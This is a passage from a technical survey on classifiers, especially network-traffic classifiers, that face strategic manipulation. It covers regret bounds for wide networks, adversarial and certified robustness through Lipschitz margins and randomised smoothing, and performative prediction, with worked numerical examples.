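where σ is the ReLU function or a smooth substitute. Each aₛ is 1 or −1 at random and never changes. The learner trains the vectors wₛ, whose entries start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If every wₛ moves by 1/√m in a helpful direction, each unit changes the output by up to 1/m, and all m units together can change it by about 1. The network can therefore learn a great deal while each unit hardly moves. This is the lazy regime.

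Because the units hardly move, few of them switch on or off for a given input. The output is then close to its tangent at the starting weights:

N(x) ≈ N₀(x) + Σ aₛ·1{unit s starts switched on}·(wₛ − wₛ⁰)·x/√m.

Here N₀ is the starting network, wₛ⁰ is the starting value of wₛ, and 1{…} is 1 if the unit is on for input x at the start and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though not in x. It amounts to a last layer on top of a frozen map, which outputs m copies of the features, each switched on or off at random.

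Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021) turn this into a regret bound in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*. They call a loss ε-nearly convex if its tangents never rise more than ε above its graph. Step 6 of the convex proof then holds with an extra ε in each round, so the regret is at most the usual bound plus εT.

For smooth units, the size of ε follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the slope of σ is at most C and changes at a rate of at most C, that inputs have length 1, and that all the weights together stay within a distance R of their starting point. Any two allowed settings are then at most 2R apart, and the tangent misjudges the network's output by at most C(2R)²/(2√m) = 2CR²/√m. If the loss is convex in the output and has a slope of at most L, then ε is 2CLR²/√m, and online gradient descent has

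Regret(T) ≤ 3CLR√T + 2CLR²T/√m.

With C = L = R = 1 and 40,000 units, the bound is about 0.02 per round after 100,000 rounds. A network of that size with 100 features would have 4 million trained weights. If the learner had to compete with networks ten times as far from the initial weights, it would need 10,000 times as many units to keep the bound's second term the same.

The inequality holds for every input of length 1, so it still holds if a generator chooses its features after seeing the current weights. The algorithm takes only one gradient step per round, unlike the methods based on the Littlestone dimension or an optimisation oracle. For external regret, its guarantee is the closest to the one Li and colleagues asked for.

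Chen, Minasyan and colleagues also treat deep ReLU networks. To ensure that the comparators can do more than trivial tasks, they define the interpolation dimension of a class as the largest k for which the class can fit any labels on any k inputs that are at least γ apart. Their theorem guarantees an interpolation dimension of at least k, but the required width grows as k³⁶ times the number of features to the power 3/2. For k = 10 and 100 features, that is 10³⁹ units per layer, even before including the constants and the dependence on depth and γ. A much narrower network may well fit ten flows, but the theorem would not apply to it.

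*Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) proves a related bound for two-layer ReLU networks. An adversary may choose a new convex loss in each round, but the samples come independently from one fixed distribution. If the weights stay within distance D of their initial values and the other constants are 1, the average regret is of order D/√T + D^(3/2)/m^(1/4). The table shows how the width must grow for an average regret of ε with everything else fixed.

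| Result | Units | Who may choose the samples | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, two layers | smooth | an adversary | order 1/ε² |
| Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, deep | ReLU | an adversary | order 1/ε⁶ |
| Chen, Wang and Kolar | ReLU | a fixed distribution | order 1/ε⁴ |

Manipulation violates the assumption of a fixed distribution, because the features then depend on the current model. Chen, Wang and Kolar also assume that samples rarely lie very close to any given plane through the origin. Units switch on and off at such planes, so the tangent is least accurate there. Generators that all stop at the decision boundary could cluster near such a plane.

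### How easy lazy networks are to manipulate

The regret bounds compare the learner only with networks close to the starting weights. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, small changes to the input can flip the output of every such network. They study two-layer ReLU networks of the form above, with d features and inputs of length 1, in which no wₛ moves further than C₀/√m from its start. For any given input, with high probability over the starting weights, moving the input by one gradient step of length of order 1/√d changes the sign of the output. This holds for all these networks at once, however the operator trained them. So, for any distribution of inputs, an attacker who can change inputs by this much can cause an error on at least 90% of them.

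The fragility comes from the random starting weights. Before training, the random signs largely cancel, so the output is typically about 0.7 in size. But each wₛ has a length of about √d, and the slope of the output in x has a length of about 0.7√d, so moving x by about 1/√d along the slope is enough to change the output's sign. Training in the lazy regime changes the output by at most C₀, and it changes the slope too little to matter when d is large.

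The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and C₄·exp(d^0.24), where C₄ is an unspecified constant. For 100 features, the lower limit is about 63,000 and the exponential is only about 20, so no width qualifies unless C₄ is above 3,000. If C₄ is 1, the theorem applies only to data with more than about 3 million features.

The experiments are more relevant to data of ordinary size. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, on images reduced to d pixels, with d between 25 and 784. All the lazily trained networks had test errors below 1%, and the smallest change that flipped a prediction shrank roughly as 1/√d. They then trained networks on altered images and moved the weights back into the lazy region after every step. With 1,000 units and C₀ = 10, accuracy on altered images dropped sharply once the alterations exceeded about 5/√d, and soon reached zero.

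For 784 pixels, 5/√d is 0.18, a small change to an input of length 1. For traffic with 100 features, it would be 0.5, or half the length of the feature vector. If the same rule held for traffic, a lazy network could withstand fairly large manipulations. But traffic classes are probably harder to tell apart than the digits zero and one, so the threshold may be lower.

In another experiment, on 784-pixel images with alterations of size 0.2, networks became fully robust against the attacks tested once their units could move slightly further than 25/√m. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime.

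Wang and colleagues' theorem does not cover all the networks in the regret bounds. The two-layer theorem of Chen, Minasyan and colleagues limits only the total movement of the weights, so a few units may move much further than C₀/√m. Their units also start in pairs with equal weights and opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues rule out by assuming independent signs. The two units in each pair cancel, so the network initially outputs 0 everywhere and has no random slope for an attacker to use. It remains open whether the paired networks include good robust comparators.

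### Robust networks near the starting weights

Zhang and colleagues prove that robust networks can exist close to random starting weights if the data are well separated. They treat adversarial training as online gradient descent. In each round, an adversary alters the training samples in response to the current network, and the learner takes a gradient step that treats the altered samples as fixed. The average loss on the altered samples is then at most the worst-case loss of any nearby network, plus ε. This extends the earlier inequality for the last layer to a whole network.

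To prove that some nearby network has a low worst-case loss, Zhang and colleagues start from the function

f*(x) = y₁q(x₁·x) + … + yₙq(xₙ·x),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training samples and y₁ to yₙ their labels. The polynomial q is close to 1 for inputs near a given sample and close to 0 for inputs near any other, so each altered sample gets the label of its original. They then show that a wide ReLU network near its starting weights can approximate f*.

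This is consistent with the result of Wang and colleagues, because the two papers scale their networks differently. In Zhang and colleagues' network, the random output and slope at the start are smaller by a factor of m^(1/3), which is 100 for a million units. Each unit may also move further, relative to its starting length, by a factor of the same order. The learned part of the network can then outweigh the random part, even though the network is still nearly linear in its weights. Wang and colleagues do question the assumption that a robust network exists near the start, which is made in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, the earlier proof that needed exponential width.

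The separation condition is demanding. If every two samples are at least δ apart and the adversary can move them by ρ, the sufficient width is a polynomial in the number of features and in (n/ε)^(1/γ), with γ = δ(δ − 2ρ). For random high-dimensional data, δ is about 1.2, and with ρ = 0.05 the exponent 1/γ is below 1. With δ = 0.2 and the same ρ, the exponent is 50, so for 1,000 samples and ε = 0.1, (n/ε)^(1/γ) alone is 10²⁰⁰. The condition applies even to samples with the same label, so two nearly identical flows from one application would violate it.

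Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, remove the separation condition and allow noisy labels. They prove that adversarial training can bring a wide two-layer ReLU network's adversarial error on new samples arbitrarily close to the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Training must stop early so that the weights stay near their starting values. It also requires an oracle that finds the most harmful alteration of every sample, which is a non-convex problem for a network. The samples come independently from one distribution, and the adversary alters each within a fixed set, so the result gives no regret bound for flows that arrive in an adversarial order.

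Li and Telgarsky also show that a nearly optimal surrogate loss does not guarantee few errors under manipulation. Suppose a deserving and an undeserving flow are equally common and each can send the other's features. A network that outputs 0 everywhere has the lowest possible worst-case loss. A network that outputs 0.001 for the deserving flow's features and −0.001 for the other's has almost the same loss. But the adversary can make this second network wrong every time by swapping the features, whereas accepting everyone is wrong only half the time. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.002 makes the network accept everyone. Li and Telgarsky prove that choosing the best threshold after training is enough to fix this problem in general. An online learner would also have to learn that threshold.

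### Convex programs for two-layer networks

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) make training exactly convex without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. On a fixed set of samples, a ReLU unit can produce only a limited number of on/off patterns. With one feature and a trainable constant, for example, a unit is on for all samples to one side of its threshold, so n distinct samples allow only 2n patterns. For a given pattern, the unit's output on each sample is linear in its weights.

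The method replaces the original weights with a pair of weight vectors for every possible pattern, one for units that add to the score and one for units that subtract from it. Linear constraints make sure that each vector produces its pattern. The scores are linear in the new variables, so the hinge loss is convex in them. An ordinary penalty on squared weights becomes a penalty on the lengths of the new vectors. If the original network has enough units, the convex problem has the same minimum as the original, and its solution gives the weights of an optimal network.

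The amount of computation depends on the number of patterns. With 100 features, 100,000 samples in general position allow about 10³³⁹ patterns. In *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) instead use a random selection of patterns, which gives an approximate solution with a manageable amount of computation.

Their version for adversarial training also requires each unit to keep its pattern under every allowed alteration of every sample. Each score is then linear over the allowed alterations, so its worst case is easy to compute and the problem stays convex. But the requirement excludes many useful units. If samples lie at −1.5, 0 and 1.5 and generators can move them by 0.4, a unit's threshold may lie between 0.4 and 1.1 but not between 0 and 0.4. If generators can move samples by more than 0.75, no threshold can lie between neighbouring samples,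 and the network is linear over the whole range.

These programs do not give an online learner directly, because each new flow can add patterns and so change the set of variables, while the regret proof compares weights from one fixed set. They also cannot serve as the oracle for follow the perturbed leader, because that algorithm adds a different random tilt to each weight and the reformulation works only if the objective treats all units alike.

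An operator could fix random planes in advance and give each plane a weight vector that counts only for inputs on one side of it. If the constraints are dropped, the score is linear in these vectors, and ROLC-NC's bound applies. This is a frozen map, much like the one in the lazy regime. But the constraints made each term fall to zero at the plane where it switches off. Without them, the score can jump at a plane, and a generator close to the plane can change its score sharply with a tiny alteration.

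### Losses that are convex in the predictions

The last approach leaves the network unrestricted and uses the fact that common losses are convex in its predictions. It comes from the study of performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues introduced this term in 2020 for predictions that change the data they are about. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, where customers change their finances to get a better score. It also counts adversarial attacks as performative prediction.

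Let D(w) be the distribution of the data after the operator deploys model w. The performative risk of w is its average loss on D(w). As before, w is stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(w). When data arrive at random, always using the model with the lowest performative risk gives zero Stackelberg regret on average, and always using a stable model gives zero external regret.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the weights. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights.

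*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* replaces it with strong convexity in the predictions. The squared error satisfies this condition, but the hinge loss does not, because it consists of straight pieces. In exchange, the theorem assumes more about the data:

- The data depend on the model only through its predictions f. If the predictions change from f to f′, the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions is at most ε times the average squared change in the predictions. This divergence integrates (p′ − p)²/p, where p and p′ are the old and new densities.
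- Averages of squared differences between predictions do not change by more than a factor of C when one replaces the original distribution with the one that a model produces.

Let μ measure the strength of the convexity and let M be the largest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. If any average of two available prediction functions is also available, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable predictions by at most √(Cε)·M/μ, so retraining converges whenever this factor is below 1. Networks of a fixed size do not meet the averaging condition, so for them the paper uses the squared error and doubles the factor. Retraining then comes within some distance of the stable predictions, and that distance depends on how well the networks can approximate the ideal ones.

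The chi-squared condition excludes many manipulating generators. The divergence is infinite if the new data include values that were impossible before. When generators stop exactly at the decision boundary, any movement of the boundary creates such values. Generators that care only about the label can also react sharply when a tiny change moves the prediction across the threshold. If a feature is normally distributed and every generator shifts it by the same amount, the divergence is finite but grows quickly with the size of the shift, from 1.7 at one standard deviation to about 8,100 at three.

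The theorem fails if one instead measures how far the data move, although that measure would suit generators with limited reach better. In the paper's counterexample, a model has a single multiplier u between 1 and 3, and retraining always sets the new u to 3.75 divided by the old one. An operator who starts from 1.5 gets 2.5, then 1.5 again, and keeps alternating between the two forever, however weakly the data react by this measure.

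The paper's model of manipulation, called resample-if-rejected, satisfies the conditions. The classifier rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk of default, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant gets a new, randomly drawn set of features. With the squared error, the factor for networks is 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 only if δ is above two thirds. The guarantee therefore holds only if the classifier rejects even the safest applicants more than two thirds of the time.

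The experiments used Give Me Some Credit, the dataset of borrowers from the earlier tests of best responses, and a network with six hidden units. Each rejected applicant copied the easily changed features, such as the number of open credit lines, of another applicant chosen at random. Retraining converged for δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts. But at δ = 0.9, every applicant has at least a 90% chance of rejection, so the choice of network has little effect on the data. Under the full resampling model, no network can change the density of any kind of applicant by more than 10%. Real generators would also choose their new features to suit the classifier instead of drawing them at random.

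The paper suggests that a stable network relies less on the features that applicants can change, since random replacement makes them less informative. That may make it more robust, but a stable network need not be the most accurate one. Minimising performative risk directly takes many more retrainings. The paper compares its method with an algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues that does this without convexity. That algorithm needs on the order of 1/αᵏ retrainings to get within α of the optimum, where k is a measure of dimension. For α = 0.1 and k = 10, that is on the order of 10 billion. The number needed to approach a stable model grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

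These convergence results assume that the operator sees the whole distribution after each deployment. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) covers what the operator can infer from a sample when the sample, the wider population or both react to the predictions. In the worst case, these reactions make the predictions look right in the sample but wrong in the population. The paper's bounds imply that the more the predictions change people's behaviour, the less the operator can learn from it, although retraining on samples that have already reacted can improve the guarantees.

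## Certified robustness of single decisions

A regret bound limits a learner's total loss over many rounds, but it does not show whether manipulation changed the label of a particular flow. A certificate can show this by proving that no change to the flow's features within a stated distance, called the radius, alters the label. It requires no comparator and no assumption about the order of the flows. The loss does not have to be convex in the weights, because the weights are fixed while the operator computes the certificate.

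### From a cost to a radius

Suppose a generator gains at most G by changing a decision, and moving its features by a distance d costs γd². A rational generator never moves further than √(G/γ), because the cost would exceed the gain. For G = 1 and γ = 0.8, the default cost in Li and colleagues' experiments, this limit is √1.25, or about 1.118. If the network's decision on the true features has a certificate with a larger radius, the generator would lose by changing it. This holds even for a clairvoyant generator, because the certificate covers every point within the radius, including those that an approximate search for the best response would miss.

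The operator sees only the features x̂ that the generator sent, but the same argument applies starting from x̂. If the radius at x̂ is larger than 1.118, the true features lie within it, and the network would have given them the same label. The operator then knows that manipulation did not affect the decision.

An operator could therefore give priority only to flows that the network accepts with a radius above 1.118. A flow whose true features the network would refuse cannot pass this test, because those features would lie within that radius, where the network accepts everything. For a linear classifier, the rule moves the boundary back by the generators' reach, as the strategic perceptron does. With certificates, the rule works for a boundary of any shape. However, honest, deserving flows close to the boundary lose their priority.

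A certified decision is stable but may be wrong. In the moving-window example, the score |x − w| − 0.05 never changes by more than x does. A deserving flow at the centre of the window scores −0.05, so the network refuses it and would still refuse it after any change in x smaller than 0.05.

The limit of √(G/γ) applies to generators that care only about the label. Li and colleagues' generators care about the scores, so no fixed G limits their gain. If the combination of scores that matters to a generator changes by at most K per unit of distance, its best response is a move of at most K/(2γ). For their default preferences and a linear classifier with weights of size 1, this bound equals the shift of 5.8 calculated earlier, so a certificate would need a radius of at least 5.8.

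### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a network gives priority when its score f(x) is positive, and f(x) = m. For any other features x′,

f(x′) ≥ m − L‖x′ − x‖,

which stays positive as long as x′ is closer to x than m/L. The radius is therefore the size of the score divided by L. With L = 1, a score of 1.2 is enough to rule out manipulation by the generator above.

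With more than two classes, the margin M between the highest and second-highest scores replaces the score. If the whole list of scores changes by at most L per unit of distance, the difference between any two changes by at most √2·L, so the radius is M/(√2·L). A network with four traffic classes and L = 1 would need a margin of 1.58 to reach a radius of 1.118. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on this approach, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise how little computation it takes, since classifying the sample already produces the margin.

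It is hard to find a small L that is provably correct. The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and for a ReLU it is 1. But this product can be far larger than the network's true constant. If one layer multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite, the two together change nothing. Their combined constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 100, so using the product as L would make the radius a hundred times too small.

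A large margin does not certify that a decision is robust unless the constant L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on the photograph, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph.

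Builders of such networks usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product is at most 1. Brau and colleagues distinguish three methods:

- A penalty in the training loss pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves all lengths. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the constant may exceed 1.
- A fixed formula turns freely trainable numbers into a weight matrix that never stretches a vector, whatever the numbers are.
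- The training algorithm moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices, so each update leads from one such matrix to another.

The network also has to learn large margins, or its certificates will be valid but cover only tiny perturbations. One suitable loss is a hinge loss that reaches zero only when the margin is at least √2·L times the desired radius.

Mistakes in computing L can invalidate a certificate. A common method for finding the most a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the answer from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable errors in the reference code of one certification method. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the code certified 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more images than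 the code had left uncertified.

### Voting over random noise

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for any network, even one whose weights the operator cannot inspect. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each feature, classifies many noisy copies of the flow, and uses the majority label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. For two classes, the radius is

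σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.163, just above the limit of 1.118.

The proof asks how far the majority could shrink when the features move by a distance d:

1. Many networks give the majority label with probability p at x. Among them, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics identifies the one whose probability falls most after the move. It is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the move.
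2. For this classifier to have probability p at x, its boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
3. After a move of d towards the boundary, the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).
4. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other network with the same p does at least as well.

Smoothing also certifies a decision by dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however sharply the original network's output changes.

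More noise makes a given radius easier to certify but erases fine detail. To certify a radius of 1.118, p must be at least 0.987 when σ = 0.5, but only 0.87 when σ = 1. In the moving-window example, noise with σ = 0.5 moves even a flow at the centre of the 0.1-wide window outside it 92% of the time, so the smoothed network accepts every flow. This defeats the generator that followed the window, but if flows inside the window should be refused, the smoothed network wrongly accepts them.

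The operator can only estimate p, so it has to use a lower confidence bound in the formula. Suppose it classifies 200 noisy copies of each flow and allows a 0.1% chance of error per flow. Even if all 200 copies get the same label, the bound on p is only 0.966 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.91. A radius of 1.118 requires about 540 copies, all with the same label. At this error rate, up to 100 certificates in a run of 100,000 flows could be false on average. The operator also has to draw the noise after the flow arrives, because a generator with access to the noise could search for features that make the estimate of p misleading.

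Large images require far more computation. *RRISE* (2026) proposes a way to predict the radius with less sampling. It reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by sampling up to 100,000 noisy copies of each took over 1,500 GPU hours. That is about 108 seconds per image, compared with less than 10 milliseconds per flow for ROLC-NC.

### Propagating bounds through the network

Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, a range for each unit's output that holds for all permitted inputs. In the packet-length network, max{0, x − 1} + max{0, −x − 1}, a flow with x = 2 that can change by up to 0.4 has x between 1.6 and 2.4. The first unit's output is then between 0.6 and 1.4 and the second's is 0, so the score is always positive and the flow keeps its priority.

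Simple ranges ignore how units depend on each other. The network max{0, x} + max{0, −x} computes |x|, which is at most 1 for x between −1 and 1. But each unit's range is 0 to 1, so the method gives an upper limit of 2, as if both units could be fully active at once. Better methods bound each unit's output with sloping lines instead of constants. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, a paper on certificates for traffic classifiers, object that these methods need a new design for each type of layer. Exact verification avoids loose limits, but it is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

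### Current results on images

Certified accuracy is the share of test samples that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for changes measured by L2 distance, the straight-line distance this section has used so far.

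*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best recent results for Lipschitz networks, using a network with orthogonal matrices and up to two billion weights. For smoothing at larger radii, the best recent results are in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). Its method uses one model to remove noise from each noisy image before classification, and trains the classifier on the cases where that model errs most.

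| Images | Method | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 0.75 | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
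| ImageNet | Smoothing | 3.0 | 29% | 68% |

Smoothing certifies almost three times as many ImageNet images as the Lipschitz network at a radius of 1. But it classifies 10,000 noisy copies of each image and relies on large pretrained models, and its certificates have a small chance of being false. The ImageNet figures for smoothing come from only 100 images, so the 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

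An L2 certificate also gives a guarantee for L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single feature. If d features each change by at most ε, the L2 distance is at most ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a radius of 1 covers changes of up to 0.018 to every number at once, or 4.6 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For a flow with 100 features, a radius of 1.118 would cover changes of up to 0.11 to each.

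The best uncertified CIFAR-10 network that Brau and colleagues cite keeps 74% accuracy under the strongest known attacks. They do not give the norm or radius of that test, so the figure is not directly comparable with those in the table. Training the network took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers extrapolate that reaching the accuracy plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations. More data also helps Lipschitz networks, but slowly. In one study, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5%.

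### Certificates for network traffic

A single distance suits images better than traffic, because every pixel measures the same thing. Traffic features include durations, counts and sizes, which vary on different scales and differ in how hard they are to change. BARS learns a different noise distribution for each feature and gives each its own radius. In tests on three traffic-analysis systems, it certified larger regions than ordinary smoothing and took 99% less time on average than exact verification. Wang, Wang and colleagues say the method also works for other tabular data with mixed features.

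Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, adds noise only to features that a sender controls directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. The classifiers are language models that read a flow's features as text and decide whether the flow is an attack. Li scales each controllable feature to a range of 0 to 1 and assumes that a sender can change it by up to 0.05. One dataset has 14 such features and another has 25, so the certificates need L2 radii of 0.19 and 0.25 respectively.

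At those radii, between 55% and 100% of the samples in the two datasets were correctly classified and certified, depending on the model and the amount of noise. These results required training on noisy copies. Without such training, certified accuracy in a more basic test was between 14% and 33% in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and 57% in the fourth. On a third dataset, the standard training failed, with at most 24% certified, but training on additional noisy copies raised the figures for the two models to 76% and 69%.

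The median certified radius was between 0.45 and 0.96. By the cost argument, a radius R stops a generator with gain G if γ exceeds G/R². For a gain of 1, a radius of 0.45 is enough only if γ is above 4.9, and a radius of 0.96 only if γ is above 1.1. The default γ of 0.8 would be too low in both cases if it applied to features scaled this way.

Distance is also a poor measure of effort for some of these features. A flag in a packet header is either 0 or 1, so changing it counts as a distance of 1, well outside a radius of 0.25, even though a sender may be able to do so with almost no effort. Port numbers can be close together but indicate different services. If the full range of 65,535 is scaled to 1, the ports for unencrypted and encrypted web traffic, 80 and 443, are only 0.006 apart. Li's certificates also hold the remaining features fixed, but a sender that delays its packets changes the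 average gap between packets in the whole connection, which one of the datasets treats as outside the sender's direct control.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertTA*, instead certify against changes to the packets. Their noise lengthens packets, delays them and inserts dummy ones, as a sender could. An inserted packet shifts all later ones, so a distance between fixed lists of features describes the change poorly. They tested six traffic classifiers on two datasets and report much stronger guarantees than BARS and two other methods, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered traffic. They also combined the certificates with a detector for unusual traffic, so that the certificates cover small changes and the detector flags large ones.

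Other work defines distances for inputs that are not lists of numbers. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing to inputs with both discrete and continuous parts. Brau and colleagues describe a method for text that measures the radius in insertions, deletions and substitutions. A similar certificate for traffic could count inserted packets, but the operator would still need to know how much money or effort each one takes the sender.

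### Adversarial training

Certificates are useful only if the network has learned to keep its boundary away from the samples. Adversarial training pursues this directly, by solving a min-max problem:

min over W of the average over samples (x, y) of max over ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ν of ℓ(y·N(x̂)).

Here W is the network's weights, N is its score and ν is the greatest distance an attacker can move a sample. In practice, training alternates between a few gradient steps on x̂, which raise the loss, and a gradient step on W, which lowers it. The search for x̂ may miss the worst alteration, so the loss that training minimises can be lower than the true worst-case loss. The resulting network is often harder to manipulate, but this training provides no certificate.

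The guarantees described earlier for adversarial training need very wide networks. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) prove a guarantee for two-layer networks of any width, with the second layer's weights held fixed. The units are leaky ReLUs, which output max{αz, z} for some α between 0 and 1. Unlike ordinary ReLUs, they have a nonzero slope when z is negative, so they cannot get stuck outputting zero for every input.

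The theorem assumes that samples come independently from one distribution, that their length is at most R, and that some linear classifier separates the classes with a margin ρ larger than ν. Training on about

64(R + ν)²/((ρ − ν)²α²ε²)

samples then produces, at some point, a network with an expected robust error of at most 2ε, in a restricted sense explained below. For R = 1, ρ = 0.2, ν = 0.1 and α = 0.9, reaching an error of 10% takes just under 4 million samples. The number grows without limit as the attacker's reach approaches the margin.

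Mianjy and Arora also prove that the search for x̂ succeeds, which earlier results had assumed. To do this, they change the loss that the search maximises. The usual cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with z = y·N(x̂), is nearly flat when the network classifies x̂ correctly by a wide margin, so the search starts slowly. Their replacement, −log(1 + eᶻ), is steep in the same region. At z = 5, the slopes of the two losses have magnitudes 0.007 and 0.993, respectively.

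The theorem counts only attacks that make the network wrong by a clear amount. If the weights are scaled so that the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, an attack counts only if the wrong score is at least 2ν(1 − α) in size. But an attacker with reach ν can change the score by at most ν. If α is below one half, no attack on a correctly classified sample can count, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond ordinary accuracy. In practice, α is usually much smaller than that. Mianjy and Arora point out that smaller second-layer weights make the threshold as low as desired. But smaller weights also shrink all the network's scores in the same proportion, so the same attacks remain uncounted.

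With α = 0.9, the threshold is only 0.2ν and the guarantee is meaningful, but the network is almost linear. A lemma in the proof suggests how to avoid this limitation, because it holds for any attack used in training. If training used an oracle that always found the worst alteration, the bound would cover all attacks within reach for any positive α.

The separability assumption also makes a neural network largely unnecessary. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a linear classifier would be enough for data that satisfy it, and the strategic perceptron already had a mistake bound for linearly separable data, even when an adversary chooses the order of the samples.

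### Certificates while the network keeps learning

A certificate applies to one set of weights, so an online learner needs new certificates after each update. Smoothing can provide these for any network. Two of the three methods for Lipschitz networks keep every layer 1-Lipschitz throughout training, so each intermediate network can in principle be certified. For speed, Hu and colleagues use approximate updates that drift slightly away from orthogonal matrices, and they correct the drift once per pass through the training data. An operator that certified decisions between corrections would have to allow for the drift.

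These methods control the Lipschitz constant but not the margins. An update that corrects one mistake can move the decision boundary closer to many other flows, so the share of certified decisions can fall without the training procedure detecting it. The regret proof does not rule this out, because the loss is still non-convex in the weights of the whole network.

If the learner trains only the last layer, the two kinds of guarantee can be combined in a short calculation. Let φ be a frozen 1-Lipschitz map whose outputs have length at most 1. The learner scores flows by w·φ(x̂), where w has length at most Z. This score has a Lipschitz constant of at most Z, so a decision has a certificate of radius r whenever the score is larger than rZ in size. With y = 1 for priority flows and −1 for ordinary ones, let the learner minimise

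max(0, 2 − y·w·φ(x̂)/(rZ)).

This loss is convex in w. It is at least 1 whenever the decision is wrong, or is right but has a score too small for a certificate of radius r. Its gradient has norm at most 1/(rZ), and any two allowed weight vectors are at most 2Z apart, so online gradient descent has regret at most 2√T/r.

For r = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds without delay, the bound is about 6,300. If some last layer puts all the received flows on the correct side of its boundary, at a distance of at least 0.2 measured in the outputs of φ, its total loss is zero. At most 6.3% of the learner's decisions can then be wrong or uncertified, even if the generator is clairvoyant. With a label delay of ten rounds, the limit rises to about 40% under Li and colleagues' formula.

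The condition on φ is hard to meet. If generators can move their features by 0.1, a distance of 0.3 between the classes' true features would guarantee the condition, but nobody has shown that a frozen map for real traffic separates the classes that widely.

### When the radius is wrong or unattainable

The operator has to know the generators' costs and gains to choose a radius. If γ is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the generator's reach doubles to 2.24, and at γ = 0.05, the lowest cost in Li and colleagues' experiments, it is 4.47. If the cost is c times the distance, the reach is instead G/c. If a sender pays once for software that alters all its flows, the cost per flow may be close to zero, in which case no finite radius is safe.

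If a priority flow and an ordinary flow are less than 2R apart, no network can classify both correctly and certify both at radius R, because their certified regions would overlap and the points they share would need two labels. With R = 1.118, this rules out every such pair less than 2.236 apart. In the packet-length example, undeserving flows reach up to 0.5 and deserving ones start at 1.5, so the largest radius at which both can be certified is 0.5.

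The operator must then decide what to do with honest flows near the boundary. Refusing them priority blocks manipulation but penalises honest senders. Sending them to the slower classifier that supplies the true labels would be fairer, as long as there are few of them. A generator could overload that classifier by sending it many flows with no certificate, so the operator would need to limit how many it accepts.

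### Uncertified classifiers against adapting opponents

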